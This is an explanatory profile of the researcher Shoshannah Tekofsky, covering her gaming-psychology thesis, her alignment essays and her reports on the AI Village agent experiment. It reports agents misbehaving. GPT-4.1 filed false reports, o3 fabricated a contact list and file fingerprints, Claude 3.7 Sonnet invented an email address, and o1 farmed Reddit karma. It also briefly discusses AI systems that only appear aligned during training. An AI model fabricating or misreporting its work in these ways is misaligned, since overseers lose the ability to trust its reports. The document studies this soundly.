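# Shoshannah Tekofsky on alignment researchers and the AI Village

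## Her research on game players and her move into AI safety

Shoshannah Tekofsky is a computational psychologist, which means she studies human behaviour using statistics and computing. For her doctorate, which she received from Tilburg University in the Netherlands in 2017, she studied how much the way people play video games reveals about them. She began writing about AI safety in 2022. Since 2025 she has been the main reporter on the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI systems pursue open-ended goals with little human help. She wrote nine of the twelve posts that the AI Village newsletter lists between August 2025 and July 2026. Most people who want to know what happened in the Village will learn it from her, so it matters how she interprets evidence and where she learned to do so.

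### Alignment, agents and the AI Village

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defines it as the technical project of getting a system to act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more humans, and acknowledges that "human values" is an imprecise term. The two definitions can conflict, since people sometimes intend things that they would, on reflection, condemn as contrary to their own values.

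Alignment is more pressing for a system that acts than for one that only answers questions. An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) with tools, a memory and a goal, and it takes many steps without a person spelling out each one. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the model receives a prompt with some facts about its situation, its own notes and the latest events. It replies in a fixed format that selects one tool, such as typing text, clicking at given coordinates or sending a message. A server executes the instruction, takes a screenshot and puts it into the next prompt. Most of the continuity between sessions comes from the notes. After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what to keep, and then a fresh session begins. When the notes grow too long, the agent rewrites them in a shorter form.

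Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, proposed the idea for the Village, which was to give 100 agents a computer each, let each pursue its own goal and stream it all. AI Digest tried the format with four agents, which had computers, a shared group chat and an instruction to raise as much money for charity as they could. AI Digest is a project of Sage, a US charity that the software developer Simon Willison describes as loosely affiliated with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible. Binksmith announced the experiment in *Introducing the AI Village*, a week after it started in April 2025. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the first run lasted 30 days, at about two hours a day. Anyone watching could type into the chat, and visitors helped the agents, sent them on errands and trolled them. AI Digest stopped letting viewers post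 after August 2025, once the models could make progress without help, so that an agent's strategy would more plausibly be its own.

By June 2026 the Village had more than 15 agents, which ran for four hours every weekday and usually received a new goal on Monday. Staff sent perhaps one to four steering messages a week, and agents needed their approval before contacting strangers. Later in 2026, Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, counted 27 agents running eight hours a day.

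It is unclear what kind of evidence the Village produces. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo calls it a "qualitative benchmark" of what autonomous agents can do and tend to do, and explains why he gave it $100,000. Kozobarich, who followed the daily runs as an outside observer, calls it a field site rather than a controlled experiment. Her description seems more accurate. A benchmark normally keeps the task and the scoring fixed so that systems can be compared, whereas the Village changes its goals every week or so and its membership whenever a company releases a new model. Tekofsky had trained as a researcher on nearly the opposite kind of data, numerical measurements of thousands of people playing one game.

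### Reading players from their play

In her thesis, *You are who you play you are*, Tekofsky (2017) defines player modelling as the field of AI that aims to understand and predict a player's characteristics. She examines how far personality, age and motivation each show in play.

For the first two she used Battlefield 3, an online military shooter in which teams fight over objectives. Over six weeks in the summer of 2012, more than 13,000 players visited her website, gave their age, filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire and let her fetch their records from a public database. The records held 826 statistics per player, including kills, deaths and time spent in each type of vehicle. She converted most of them into ratios, because a count of kills means little without knowing how long the player took to get them.

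Personality correlated only weakly with play style. The questionnaire scored players on the "Big Five" dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability). After filtering out corrupted and doubtful entries, she had 5,426 players and compared their five scores with 170 measures of play style, which gave 850 correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Only 58 of the 850 passed her significance test, which she had tightened to allow for the number of comparisons. None exceeded .2, so even the strongest accounts for at most 4% of the variation. Passing the test doesn't mean much by itself, because with this many players a correlation of about .055 is enough.

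Tekofsky concluded that personality and play style were unrelated in this game. Nick Yee and colleagues had found correlations of the same size among 1,040 players of the fantasy role-playing game World of Warcraft, but concluded that the link was real and robust. Tekofsky and Yee's group disagree about how large a correlation must be to matter.

Earlier laboratory studies are harder to reconcile with her result, because they reported correlations of up to .5. But one of them had only 24 participants, and in a group that small a correlation must reach about .40 to be significant, so a weak link can reach significance only if the sample exaggerates it. Tekofsky names the small samples as one likely reason for the gap. The laboratory studies also recorded play from moment to moment, down to the lines of dialogue a player picked, and she allows that personality may show in such details but not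 in career totals. A follow-up on the same players by Mateusz Bialas, Tekofsky and Pieter Spronck did find a link between nationality and the totals, with national culture accounting for 5.6% of the variation in competitive play and 4.2% in cooperative play.

Play style was far more closely related to age, which correlated with 54 of 60 measures among some 9,300 players. Older players killed and died less per hour, scored less, and preferred tanks to jets. The strongest correlation, −.417, was with the rate at which players earned new equipment. Part of that correlation may come from playing time, since the older players had played longer and the game has a limited amount of equipment to earn. In Tekofsky's regression, 46 of the measures together explained 45.7% of the variance in age.

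That is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology, and it is worth seeing what it buys. The average age in the sample was 24.87 years, with a standard deviation of 8.26. Guess 24.87 for every player, and the typical miss is 8.26 years. Now use the regression. It leaves 54.3% of the variance unexplained, and the typical miss shrinks with the square root of that share:

8.26 × √(1 − 0.457) ≈ 6.1 years

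Forty-six measures of how someone plays therefore improve the guess by about two years. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly 95% of players are within 12 years of their estimated age, so a player estimated to be 25 might be 13 or 37. The model can estimate the average age of a group more precisely because individual errors largely cancel. For 100 players estimated to be 25, the uncertainty about their average age is 6.1 years divided by √100, or about seven months, provided the model's estimates at that age aren't too high or too low on average.

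For the second half of the age study, Tekofsky collected the records of 10,942 players over the two years after the game's release. For each player and each measure, she fitted a line against playing time, which gave a starting level and a rate of change. She then averaged these for each year of age from 14 to 42 and correlated the averages with age. Kills per hour had a correlation with age of −.37 among individual players, but the average starting levels for that measure had a correlation of −.97. Tekofsky presents the two sets of results as similarly strong, but the second describes averages for each age rather than individual players. Averaging removes the differences between people of the same age, which were most of the reason the correlation was weaker among individuals.

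The averages do show clearly how speed and performance change with age. Both peak at around 20. Older players start out slower and perform worse, and with practice they make up some of the speed but do not consistently close the gap in performance. Tekofsky suggests that declining attention and memory and a weaker drive to achieve may be the causes. She did not measure these in the players, and she says the study cannot strictly establish causes.

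To study motivation, she worked with the MIT Media Lab and surveyed players of World of Warcraft, the team battle game League of Legends and two later Battlefield titles. Her questionnaire had 39 items covering 13 motives, and she validated it on 2,400 people. Twelve of the 13 motives differed between the players of different games, mostly as one would expect. Battlefield players, for example, scored higher on competition and lower on story than World of Warcraft players. She had not yet extracted these players' game records, so the study linked motives to the choice of a game but could not show whether they affect how people play. Her proposal for inferring motives from actions, the Directed Action Model, went untested.

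In the survey, emotional stability correlated at −.37 with playing to escape one's problems, nearly twice as strong as any correlation between personality and the Battlefield records. The comparison is loose because the games and the people differ. But both survey measures were self-reported, and people's descriptions of themselves may well agree with each other better than with their behavior.

All of these players were volunteers. The Battlefield 3 group performed well above the norm for the game, and about 86% of the motivation sample were men. Tekofsky expected her results to apply to other kinds of games but did not test this.

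### From games to alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), which argues that an AI far more capable than people would by default kill everyone, prompted Tekofsky to change fields. She began to study alignment part-time. About three months in, she told Akash, a writer on the forum LessWrong, in an interview that her children were her main motivation. Someone had advised her to read the existing literature for a year or two before proposing ideas. She thought this "absolutely backward", and had already published some of her own in a post called "Naive Hypotheses on AI Alignment". She had also spent a month in Berkeley, California, meeting as many people in the field as she could.

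In the interview she breaks the alignment problem into stages. People first have to decide what they want from an AI and convey it without misunderstanding. Then they have to make sure that the system has adopted that goal and hasn't just learned to appear to. Developers train a system where it cannot do much harm, so good behavior there is weak evidence of how it will behave once it can do harm. A system might even behave well in training because that earns reward, then change afterwards. Competition between developers may also bring powerful AI before anyone has solved these problems, and she thought there would be only one chance to get it right.

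The middle stage is close to her old subject because it involves inferring a disposition from a record of behaviour. Tekofsky has drawn the link herself, describing her speciality as "modeling people like agents" from behaviour logs. When she joined AI Digest's project in 2025, the logs came from AI agents, and several things that had been true of Battlefield players were not true of them.

In the thesis, the trait and the behaviour came from separate sources. She could predict a player's age from their play and check it against the age they had entered, assuming they had entered it honestly. A language model has no such independent fact to check against, so if a report calls an agent cooperative or easily distracted, the evidence for the trait is the same log that the trait is supposed to explain.

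It is also less clear whose trait it would be. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) argues that surroundings, social cues and feedback shape an agent's behaviour over time, along with the underlying model. The Village has plenty of all three. Its agents read each other's messages, so they are not independent cases as 5,426 strangers roughly are, and the Gemini models get a few more instructions than the others. There is some evidence that surroundings matter less. AI Digest ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 inside different software for four months, and Binksmith reports no major difference in competence. That was an informal impression of one model, and it concerned ability more than temperament.

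Battlefield's database recorded shots and deaths, so players could not improve their scores by misreporting what they did. An agent's log is full of the agent's own prose, including its reasoning and its notes on what it has done. This material is far richer, but some of it is false. Kozobarich describes agents that hallucinated a document, meaning they made it up and treated it as real, and then spent a day searching for it. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents took the correction for gaslighting and pointed to their logs, which proved only that they had searched. Agents also tend to keep their conclusions and drop their doubts each time they rewrite their notes.

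Tekofsky could not read everything either. The first run left her with 60 hours of footage on five channels, so for the *Season 1 Recap* she had software summarize the recordings and drew four general observations from the summaries. Her later reports also count behaviours. AI Digest has released more than a year of transcripts, and its *Interactive AI explainers* page advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people to go through them.

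## Her essays on alignment researchers, careers and collective intelligence

Tekofsky published her first post on alignment after about a month of occasional reading. Over the next year she wrote about how newcomers should work, why people disagree about the danger from AI, and whether large groups could speed up alignment research. She had no AI agents to observe yet and collected almost no data, so these essays rely on argument and other people's evidence.

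### Publishing before reading

"Naive Hypotheses on AI Alignment" (2022) starts from a common view that the field is preparadigmatic, meaning that researchers have not yet agreed on how to think about the problem. That makes new ideas valuable. Tekofsky argues that beginners have new ideas but lose them as they read, because everyone reads the same material and starts to think alike. Reading also improves a person's ideas, so she wrote hers down at once and carried on studying. She thought this worthwhile even if the chance of inspiring a more experienced researcher was below 0.1%.

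Her evidence is her own experience of having many ideas at first and seeing them crumble as she learned more. She may just have been finding out what was wrong with them, which would explain it equally well. Reading does harm only if it also makes people drop ideas that would have worked, and a beginner can't easily tell whether a dropped idea was a good one. One commenter quoted a guide for research groups that recommends following a question that interests you and letting it determine how much you read.

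She gives each of her four hypotheses only a few sentences. In the one about empathy, she supposes that a few people, given absolute power, would still try to improve each person's life according to that person's own wishes. If researchers could find the trait that sets those few apart, they might build it into an AI's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training. "Silo AI" would confine each system to particular tasks and hardware, so that it could change nothing in the world without the cooperation of several independent systems. The kill switch, an idea borrowed from the Cold War, would destroy humans and AI together if there were a catastrophic failure. Under "human alignment", she suggests that alignment looks intractable because people are inconsistent, and that the solution is to work out what humanity is aligned to.

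The empathy hypothesis drew the most useful discussion. One commenter doubted that people's values stay the same when they gain power. Tekofsky replied that the trait need not be common, so long as it exists and engineers can recreate it. She conceded that her intuition might come from the Stanford Prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. She thought later work had refuted it, which would leave less data on behaviour in extreme circumstances than she had assumed. Another commenter suggested studying lottery winners, but they still answer to the police and their neighbours. Nobody can identify the few people who would stay trustworthy with power without first giving it to them. Tekofsky saw the same difficulty in judging an AI by its behaviour in training.

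Tekofsky pointed out that people who care about animals disagree over what to do for them, and that a caring AI might sterilize everyone to prevent future suffering. Her correspondent answered that real empathy means wanting others to get what they want, which rules out sterilizing everyone. But people want incompatible things, so the AI would still need a way to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Tekofsky noticed that this leads back to "human alignment". And if people are inconsistent, there may be no single set of values to discover.

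Siloing works only while the systems don't collude, and they may lack the rival interests of the people in the branches of government that inspired the idea. A kill switch deters only an AI that cares about surviving and believes people would use the switch.

In the same post she tried to define corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. She saw the task as building an AI that is smarter than people at solving their problems but dumber at interpreting their goals. A commenter found this too narrow, arguing that a "myopic" system, one that never gives up reward now for reward later, would have no motive to disable its off switch, however well it understood what people wanted.

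Another objection concerned her reason for entering the field. She had written that either Yudkowsky was wrong and there was no problem, or he was right and she had to change her priorities. A commenter replied that he could be wrong on several points and the problem could still be large. This matters in practice, the commenter argued, because someone who thinks the situation is difficult but manageable should look for methods that work in the easier scenarios, while someone who expects near-certain disaster might ignore those methods. Tekofsky said that she didn't yet know enough to judge between the experts, but that hopelessness motivated her to act and even a 10% chance of catastrophe was too high. Her reply explained her motivation but didn't address how the difficulty of the problem should affect the choice of what to work on.

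### Personality and opinions about risk

Tekofsky ends the post with a question related to her training: does personality, which correlates with how people vote, also correlate with whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI? If so, she suggests, temperament may be distorting predictions of risk.

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 people from the effective altruism movement who did not work on technical alignment. It recruited them through forum posts and promised a $40 donation for each eligible response. Respondents filled in a Big Five questionnaire and scales for moral values, risk-taking and self-control, then rated statements about their field.

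The alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the opposite of the emotional stability that Tekofsky had measured in gamers. The effective altruists did too, though they rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. If anxious people see more danger in AI, that could explain the researchers' scores but not the effective altruists'. Whatever draws anxious people to these communities, or makes them anxious once they are there, is therefore not specific to AI. The effective altruists were more agreeable and more conscientious than the alignment researchers, each by about a third of a standard deviation, judging from the test statistics.

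AE Studio also trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, which predicted the researchers' opinions from their questionnaire scores better than chance. How much they valued liberty was the most informative score for predicting whether they supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Doing better than chance can still mean a small margin, however. One of the few correlations AE Studio gives, between discounting the future and favouring theoretical research, is .19, which accounts for 3.6% of the variation. Tekofsky had treated correlations of that size among Battlefield players as no relationship.

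A commenter suspected that the survey had mostly reached junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. A bigger problem for Tekofsky's question is that everyone in the sample had chosen to work on alignment, and more than 60% supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown. Comparing optimists with pessimists would also require surveying engineers who build AI systems and aren't worried about them.

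If that survey found a strong correlation between anxiety and pessimism, it would not show who is right. Anxious people might be overestimating the danger, or calm people might be underestimating it. Telling these apart would require comparing each group's earlier forecasts with what happened, which is impossible for a correct forecast of human extinction because no one would be alive to check it.

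The correlation would still matter to anyone who uses the number of experts who agree as evidence. If most of the people who study a risk share a temperament, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who differ. The difference depends on the size of the correlation. At .19, two people who are one standard deviation apart on the trait differ on average by about a fifth of a standard deviation in their opinion, and most of the disagreement would come from something else.

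### Advice to newcomers

Tekofsky objects to newcomers reading for a year or two first because she thinks ideas in a young field often stay unexplored for simple reasons: everyone thought somebody else was working on them, the community had decided they weren't smart, or they sounded ridiculous. She told Akash that people instead assume the remaining ideas must require extraordinary intelligence. She therefore thinks newcomers should explore "dumb" ideas, share them and worry less about their status. In her view, the community can filter strange ideas more easily than it can generate them.

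AE Studio's data partly support her. In 2024 alignment researchers generally thought that existing work did not cover the plausible approaches well. AE Studio has an interest in that finding, though, because it pursues neglected approaches. Respondents in both surveys also overestimated how highly their own community valued intelligence, by a factor of about 2.5, and the gap was widest among the effective altruists. Someone who overestimates this might well keep a half-formed idea private.

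Her historical example is less convincing. She recalled from a video series that the first person to work out imaginary numbers thought the idea ridiculous and never published it, and that others found the notes a century or two later and saw that it was right. People retell such stories only when the idea turned out to be right, so the example doesn't show a newcomer how often sharing ideas is useful.

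She is stricter about intuitions, which she calls "your feelings in a lab coat". She thinks they are a fine place to start looking, but that they don't belong in a scientific discussion until a researcher turns them into hypotheses or backs them with reasoning. In her view, two experts who explain their disagreement by citing different intuitions have only agreed to disagree.

By December 2022 she had a grant to study alignment for six months. She set out her rules for that period in *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies* (2022), which opens the seven-post sequence *Research Journals*. She worried about "audience capture", in which a person's values drift towards whatever their audience rewards. Her example is a vegan violinist whose viewers gradually encouraged him to eat enormous meals on camera. To protect herself, she committed to publishing unfinished work and unflattering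 confusions, and began by admitting that she didn't know whether she was the right person for the grant.

She also committed to exploring new paths, and gave rough odds for where each strategy would take her:

| Where the work ends up | Aiming for unexplored paths | Aiming for known paths |
|---|---|---|
| Useful and new | 10% | 1% |
| Useful but already known | 10% | 80% |
| Dead end, not explored before | 60% | 9% |
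| Dead end, already known | 20% | 10% |

These are intuitions, as she says, but they are definite enough to calculate with. Exploring makes a new and useful path ten times as likely, while the chance of doing anything useful falls from 81% to 20%. Let a known useful path be worth 1 and a new one be worth V. If dead ends are worth nothing, exploring is the better choice when

0.1 + 0.1V > 0.8 + 0.01V

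which means that V must be above about 7.8. Tekofsky, however, values a new dead end as highly as a known useful path, because it saves others the trip. The comparison then becomes

0.7 + 0.1V > 0.89 + 0.01V

and V need only be above about 2.1. Much of her case for exploring therefore rests on the value of dead ends, and a dead end helps other people only if they read about it. That makes the journal an essential part of the strategy.

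The one rule she would give every new researcher is to get a complete view of the problem and know how their own work contributes to solving it. This is in tension with her advice against reading first, because it is hard to get a complete view without learning what others in the field have done.

*Part 2 - rant on LW culture about how to do research* criticizes the research culture that Tekofsky's advice belongs to, arguing that LessWrong's norms push people away from scholarship, well-scoped projects and learning through experiments. The complaint about scholarship applies to her early advice, but the other two fit her less well because she went on to propose small experiments that, if they failed, would fail quickly. A commenter on Akash's *7 traps that we think new alignment researchers often fall into* warns that people who arrive from successful careers elsewhere can bring a fresh perspective,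 but may also believe that everything would be easier if alignment researchers only understood their old field. This warning is closer to Tekofsky's own position, since her most ambitious proposal draws heavily on psychology.

### Could groups of people solve alignment?

In *United We Align* (2023) she defines intelligence as skill at optimization, or choosing the best available option by some criterion. She gives it four properties. Motivation is what the optimizer aims at, which she assumes is independent of its intelligence. Generality is the depth of the patterns it learns. Knowing that a blue ball falls off a table is narrow, while understanding gravity is general. Type is whether the intelligence is human or artificial, and collectivity is whether one or many minds do the work.

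Collective human intelligence (CHI) is Tekofsky's term for people's ability to solve problems as a group. It depends on how many people there are, how able they are and how well they coordinate. She hopes that better-organized groups could solve alignment faster, and that the instincts that lead people to help each other could serve as a model for AI, much as neurons inspired neural networks.

She thinks coordination is the likely bottleneck. Part of her evidence is a 2010 study in which Woolley and colleagues gave groups a range of mental tasks. She reports that group performance correlated at .26 with the members' average social sensitivity, .15 with their average intelligence and .19 with the intelligence of the smartest member. She concludes that coordination mattered more than the quality of the members.

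The figures don't support that conclusion well. Social sensitivity explains only about 7% of the variation in performance, and average intelligence about 2%. The significance levels imply samples of roughly 140 to 190 groups, so the true correlation could plausibly range from .10 to .41 for social sensitivity and from .01 to .29 for average intelligence. These ranges overlap so much that average intelligence could have the stronger correlation. Social sensitivity is also, by her own definitions, a trait of individual members and therefore part of their quality. A direct test of coordination would keep the same people and change how they work together.

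The finding was also already in dispute when she published. A commenter on *United We Align* linked to a 2017 paper by Bates and Gupta and said it had failed to replicate the finding. Tekofsky replied "Well damn… Well spotted" and said she would go through the full text the following week. The dispute also affects the idea of a group intelligence factor. Psychologists infer general intelligence in individuals because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Woolley's group proposed a similar factor for groups. Without it, a team that is good at one kind of problem need not be good at another, and it makes less sense to talk about raising a group's general intelligence.

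She found a more practical model in FoldIt, an online game in which players fold proteins. Its players solved puzzles that specialists had failed to solve for years, and she reports that output grew in proportion to the number of players. Ordinary organizations eventually stop benefiting from new members because coordinating them takes too much work. She cites an estimate that research groups rarely gain from growing past about 25 people. FoldIt avoids this problem by giving every player the same incentives and a piece of work to do locally, then combining the pieces.

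She says the method suits any problem that organizers can divide in this way and reward properly. A game can reward a player for a better fold because it can score the fold. Alignment may not suit the method, because researchers have not agreed on how to score progress or even on how to think about the subject.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later proposed the AI Village, questioned her starting point that humanity is far more intelligent than any individual. He agreed that humanity has broader knowledge and is better at building rockets. But he thought it was arguably worse than the average person at pursuing long-term plans, setting priorities and reaching the truth on emotionally charged subjects. Tekofsky wholeheartedly agreed and added his comment as a footnote. The comment deserved more than a footnote, because solving alignment before a deadline requires all three abilities.

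Three of her six proposed experiments would recruit, train or connect researchers:

- To recruit leading thinkers from other fields, she would begin by asking five to ten Berkeley researchers for an hour's interview about alignment. If the approach later reached the world's top 200 minds and 1–5% of them changed fields, alignment would gain two to ten exceptional researchers.
- To train people better, she would run sessions on creativity and on finding flaws in research ideas, and work with therapists on emotional resilience, since thinking about human extinction all day is an unusual strain.
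- To help researchers work together, she would try a shared map of ideas and a dictionary of alignment terms in which users vote on the definitions.

Another experiment would use crowds to check plans written by an AI. Developers already train models on human ratings, but each rater works alone, so the group can't judge anything too complex for one person. Tekofsky would make many randomly altered versions of the AI's plan, give each evaluator a different one, and have them all improve their versions while communicating. If they arrive at the same plan, people understand it well enough to use it; otherwise, the original may contain a deception. She notes that the changes might make the plan impossible to reconstruct, that people might reconstruct the deception along with it, or that the process might be too slow and expensive. Communication could also lead to groupthink, which she describes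 elsewhere in the agenda as hard to resist even for people who know about it. A persuasive evaluator could produce agreement without anyone understanding the plan.

Her most direct attempt at alignment builds on the empathy hypothesis from 2022. She proposed to review the science of how parents and children bond, model that bonding as an algorithm and look for something an AI could use. One commenter called it circular to treat humanity as an example of alignment, because if humanity built an AI that killed everyone, humanity would turn out not to have been aligned. Another replied that people intend not to kill everyone, and that such a disaster would be a failure of ability.

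Tekofsky limits "interhuman alignment" to the instinctive and emotional desire to help, and excludes calculated trade. But FoldIt relies on incentives and companies pay wages, so much of the collective achievement she admires may owe little to the instinct she wants to copy.

She reports trying only one of the six experiments, the one meant to identify the traits of successful alignment researchers. She gave GPT-4 summaries of two forum posts, one with many upvotes and one with few, and it correctly guessed which was more popular, as it would half the time by chance. Upvotes are also an odd measure of success, given what she had written a few months earlier about social rewards. Selecting researchers by the traits that predict upvotes would build audience capture into hiring.

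Tekofsky expected that a year's work on the agenda would probably produce no positive results, and defended it as underexplored rather than unusually promising. She acknowledged that four of the six experiments would not address alignment directly, and compared the risk to a pyramid scheme in which everyone recruits and nobody does the work. She also asked whether people could keep up with AI without using AI. She had reason to ask, because AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-prediction system, had already overtaken FoldIt's players at working out the structures of existing proteins.

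## Watching AI agents raise money and organize an event

Tekofsky based her first report on automatic summaries of the recordings, so she could notice only what they included. A summary like that is more likely to mention repeated or spectacular behaviour than an uneventful hour of competent work.

Observation like this is good at finding behaviours that nobody thought to test for. For example, four agents spent days searching for a mailing list that one of them had made up, which no benchmark would have tested. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls such episodes "existence proofs". Each one shows that a behaviour can happen, but not how often or why.

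To find that out, she would need several copies of a model working on the same goal under different conditions, but the Village has only one copy of each model, with one memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded some interface errors in its notes and then treated its own misclicks as bugs. The notes might have caused this, or a fresh copy might have done the same. AI Digest also swapped models mid-goal, and visitors helped or distracted the agents. Joel Becker, who directed $71,700 in grants to the project, wrote in a comment on AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village* that the effective sample size was "tiny". He also didn't know how far to trust the set-up to show what the models could do.

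### The 2025 charity drive

The agents chose Helen Keller International, which works on global health, for their first fundraiser and collected $257 in the first week, according to Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment*. After 30 days they had raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, hosted a public question session, sent out a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It was the only one of the original four agents to last all 30 days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried similar things with less success, and AI Digest replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on day 23. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons nobody could explain. GPT-4.1 replaced it on day 12, wrote false reports about what the others were doing, and was so unhelpful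 that staff asked it to go back to sleep. OpenAI's o1 commented on Reddit to earn enough karma to post appeals, until Reddit suspended it for being a bot. Its successor, o3, mostly made images.

Tekofsky saw four patterns in this. The first was that the agents were moderately good at working together. They agreed on a charity, divided up the social media platforms and made images for each other. But they duplicated each other's donation tracking and repeatedly failed to share files, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept a social media campaign going. AI Digest later had a few agents pursue goals from the Village alone, and Tekofsky reports that they typically did about as well as the whole group, so it is doubtful that cooperating gained the agents much.

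Her second pattern was that the web is hostile to bots. Some of this was deliberate, as with the Reddit ban, and some was because pages are designed for human eyes and hands. The Claude models also limited themselves by refusing to tick a box declaring "I am not a robot".

The third pattern was poor prioritization. The agents wrote so many documents and progress trackers that staff had to urge them to do something else. Visitors made this worse by asking the agents to program games, watch cat videos or teach maths in Spanish. But even after AI Digest closed the chat to visitors, o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets.

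The fourth was lagging situational awareness, meaning that the agents didn't understand well what they had and what they could do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to email thanks to donors to encourage them to give again. It wrote the message but had no address to send it to, so it made one up. A human had to explain that debugging wouldn't make the address work. The agents also believed for weeks that they shared one computer, and discovered only on day 35 that each had its own.

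One critic divided the money by the hours that the agents had run:

$1,984 ÷ (4 agents × 2 hours × 30 days) = $1,984 ÷ 240 ≈ $8.27 an hour

This leaves out what the agents cost. In mid-2025 AI Digest estimated that running the Village around the clock would take about $500,000 a year. If that estimate covered the four agents then in the Village, it works out to about $14 for each of some 35,000 agent-hours, so the computing alone may well have cost more than the agents raised. The estimate excludes staff time and the visitors' unpaid help. The fundraising figure also doesn't show how uneven the work was. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets credit for everything, it raised $33 an hour over 60 hours. Nobody knows how much of the money came from the agents' appeals. As the critic pointed out, some donors may have given for other reasons, such as pity.

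### More capable agents, less money

In April 2026, for the Village's first anniversary, AI Digest had a newer group of agents raise money again. They collected $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the 2025 total.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Visitors in the agents' chat | Yes | No |
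| Twitter followers | Hundreds (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | About ten (GPT-5.4) |
| Main audience for the appeals | People | Other AI agents |

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to the audience. People following the Village had been the main source of donations in 2025. This time fewer people were watching, they could no longer join in the chat, and an AI fundraiser had lost some of its novelty because people were using agents at work. She thinks the agents performed better, since they built several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

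That is a plausible explanation, but the agents also spent a lot of effort on the wrong audience. They had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village, and they promoted the campaign mostly to those agents. On one blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich adds that the agents were so worried about whether people would trust an AI's appeal that they put more work into verifying the donation links than into finding donors. These were failures of prioritization, a weakness Tekofsky had identified a year earlier.

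The agents also had the wrong target because they mistook the $232 on one page for the full 2025 total, and they celebrated beating it for weeks. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a log written by a Claude model, Binksmith corrected them when they had about $300. The agents needed staff approval to contact strangers, and a bug in the new approval tool lost their first day's requests. Tekofsky fixed the bug and told the agents to be more creative, so she helped steer the campaign she later reported on.

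She presents the closed chat as showing what the agents can do with full autonomy, but they still had human help. One supporter told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. The same supporter also found broken links, suggested a game and complained that the thank-you letters were misleading.

Tekofsky, like Kozobarich, sees the Village as fieldwork, and points out that nobody can repeat the first AI fundraiser. AI Digest could still separate the models' effect on the results from the audience's by having old and new models run rival campaigns in the same week, so that both face the same public and are equally novel to it.

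### An event for 100 people

AI Digest let the agents choose their second goal, and they wanted to write an interactive story. After staff hinted that this was a modest ambition, the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter to organize an event for 100 people. AI Digest's *Village blog* lists Tekofsky's account of what followed as "The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event".

The agents started on May 15, 2025. GPT-4.1 wrote "Resonance", a science-fiction story in which the audience votes on what the hero does next, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how o3 meanwhile invented a budget and began looking for a venue. Over 26 days the agents sent eight emails to venues, only one of which came from o3. One venue quoted $7,500. When a library in Oakland didn't reply, Claude Opus 4 concluded that they would have to phone, which none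 of the agents could do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked staff to make the call, and o3 insisted it was handling everything. A visitor offered to call instead, then pointed out that the agents could book online.

Staff eventually told them to give up on venues and pick a public park. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

The agents lost more time on the mailing list. o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up a list of 93 contacts that o3 had made up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet thought it was being told to create the file, and made an empty one with "93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, although several people told them that the list had never existed. o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there. According to Binksmith, one agent had hallucinated the sign-ups and the others had written them into their notes, where they looked like any other fact.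 Claude Opus 4 finally tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, and got the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. At two hours a day, the search took up about a sixth of the time they had before the event.

Even the order of events is uncertain. Tekofsky describes the choice of the park first and then the list, but AI Digest's log *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* dates the list to Day 63 of the Village and the instruction to pick a park to Day 70. AI Digest had a Claude model write the log and warns that it may contain inaccuracies. If the log is right, the agents may have neglected publicity because they thought they already had 93 contacts.

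Two days before the event, the agents believed nobody had signed up, until Claude Opus 4 checked the form and found eight names. Twenty-three people came on June 18.

Larissa Schiavo, who hosted the event, worked with Eleos AI Research, an organization that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. In *Primary Hope*, Schiavo recalls answering Claude 3.7 Sonnet's request for a host on Twitter the day before the event. Claude replied within 15 minutes and promised a step-by-step guide, which never came. She sent three more emails, not realizing that the agents were offline, and decided to go anyway. She brought a laptop and a satellite internet link because the park has poor reception. The slides reached her at 6:08 p.m. for a 7 p.m. start. After the audience's first vote, the next part of the story made no sense, so she asked about it in the chat, and the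 agents fixed the slides while everyone waited.

The audience was mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, and others interested in AI safety. Only eight people had signed up two days before the event, so she may have brought much of the crowd herself. She was less essential as a host, because two people Claude Opus 4 had emailed had also agreed to host.

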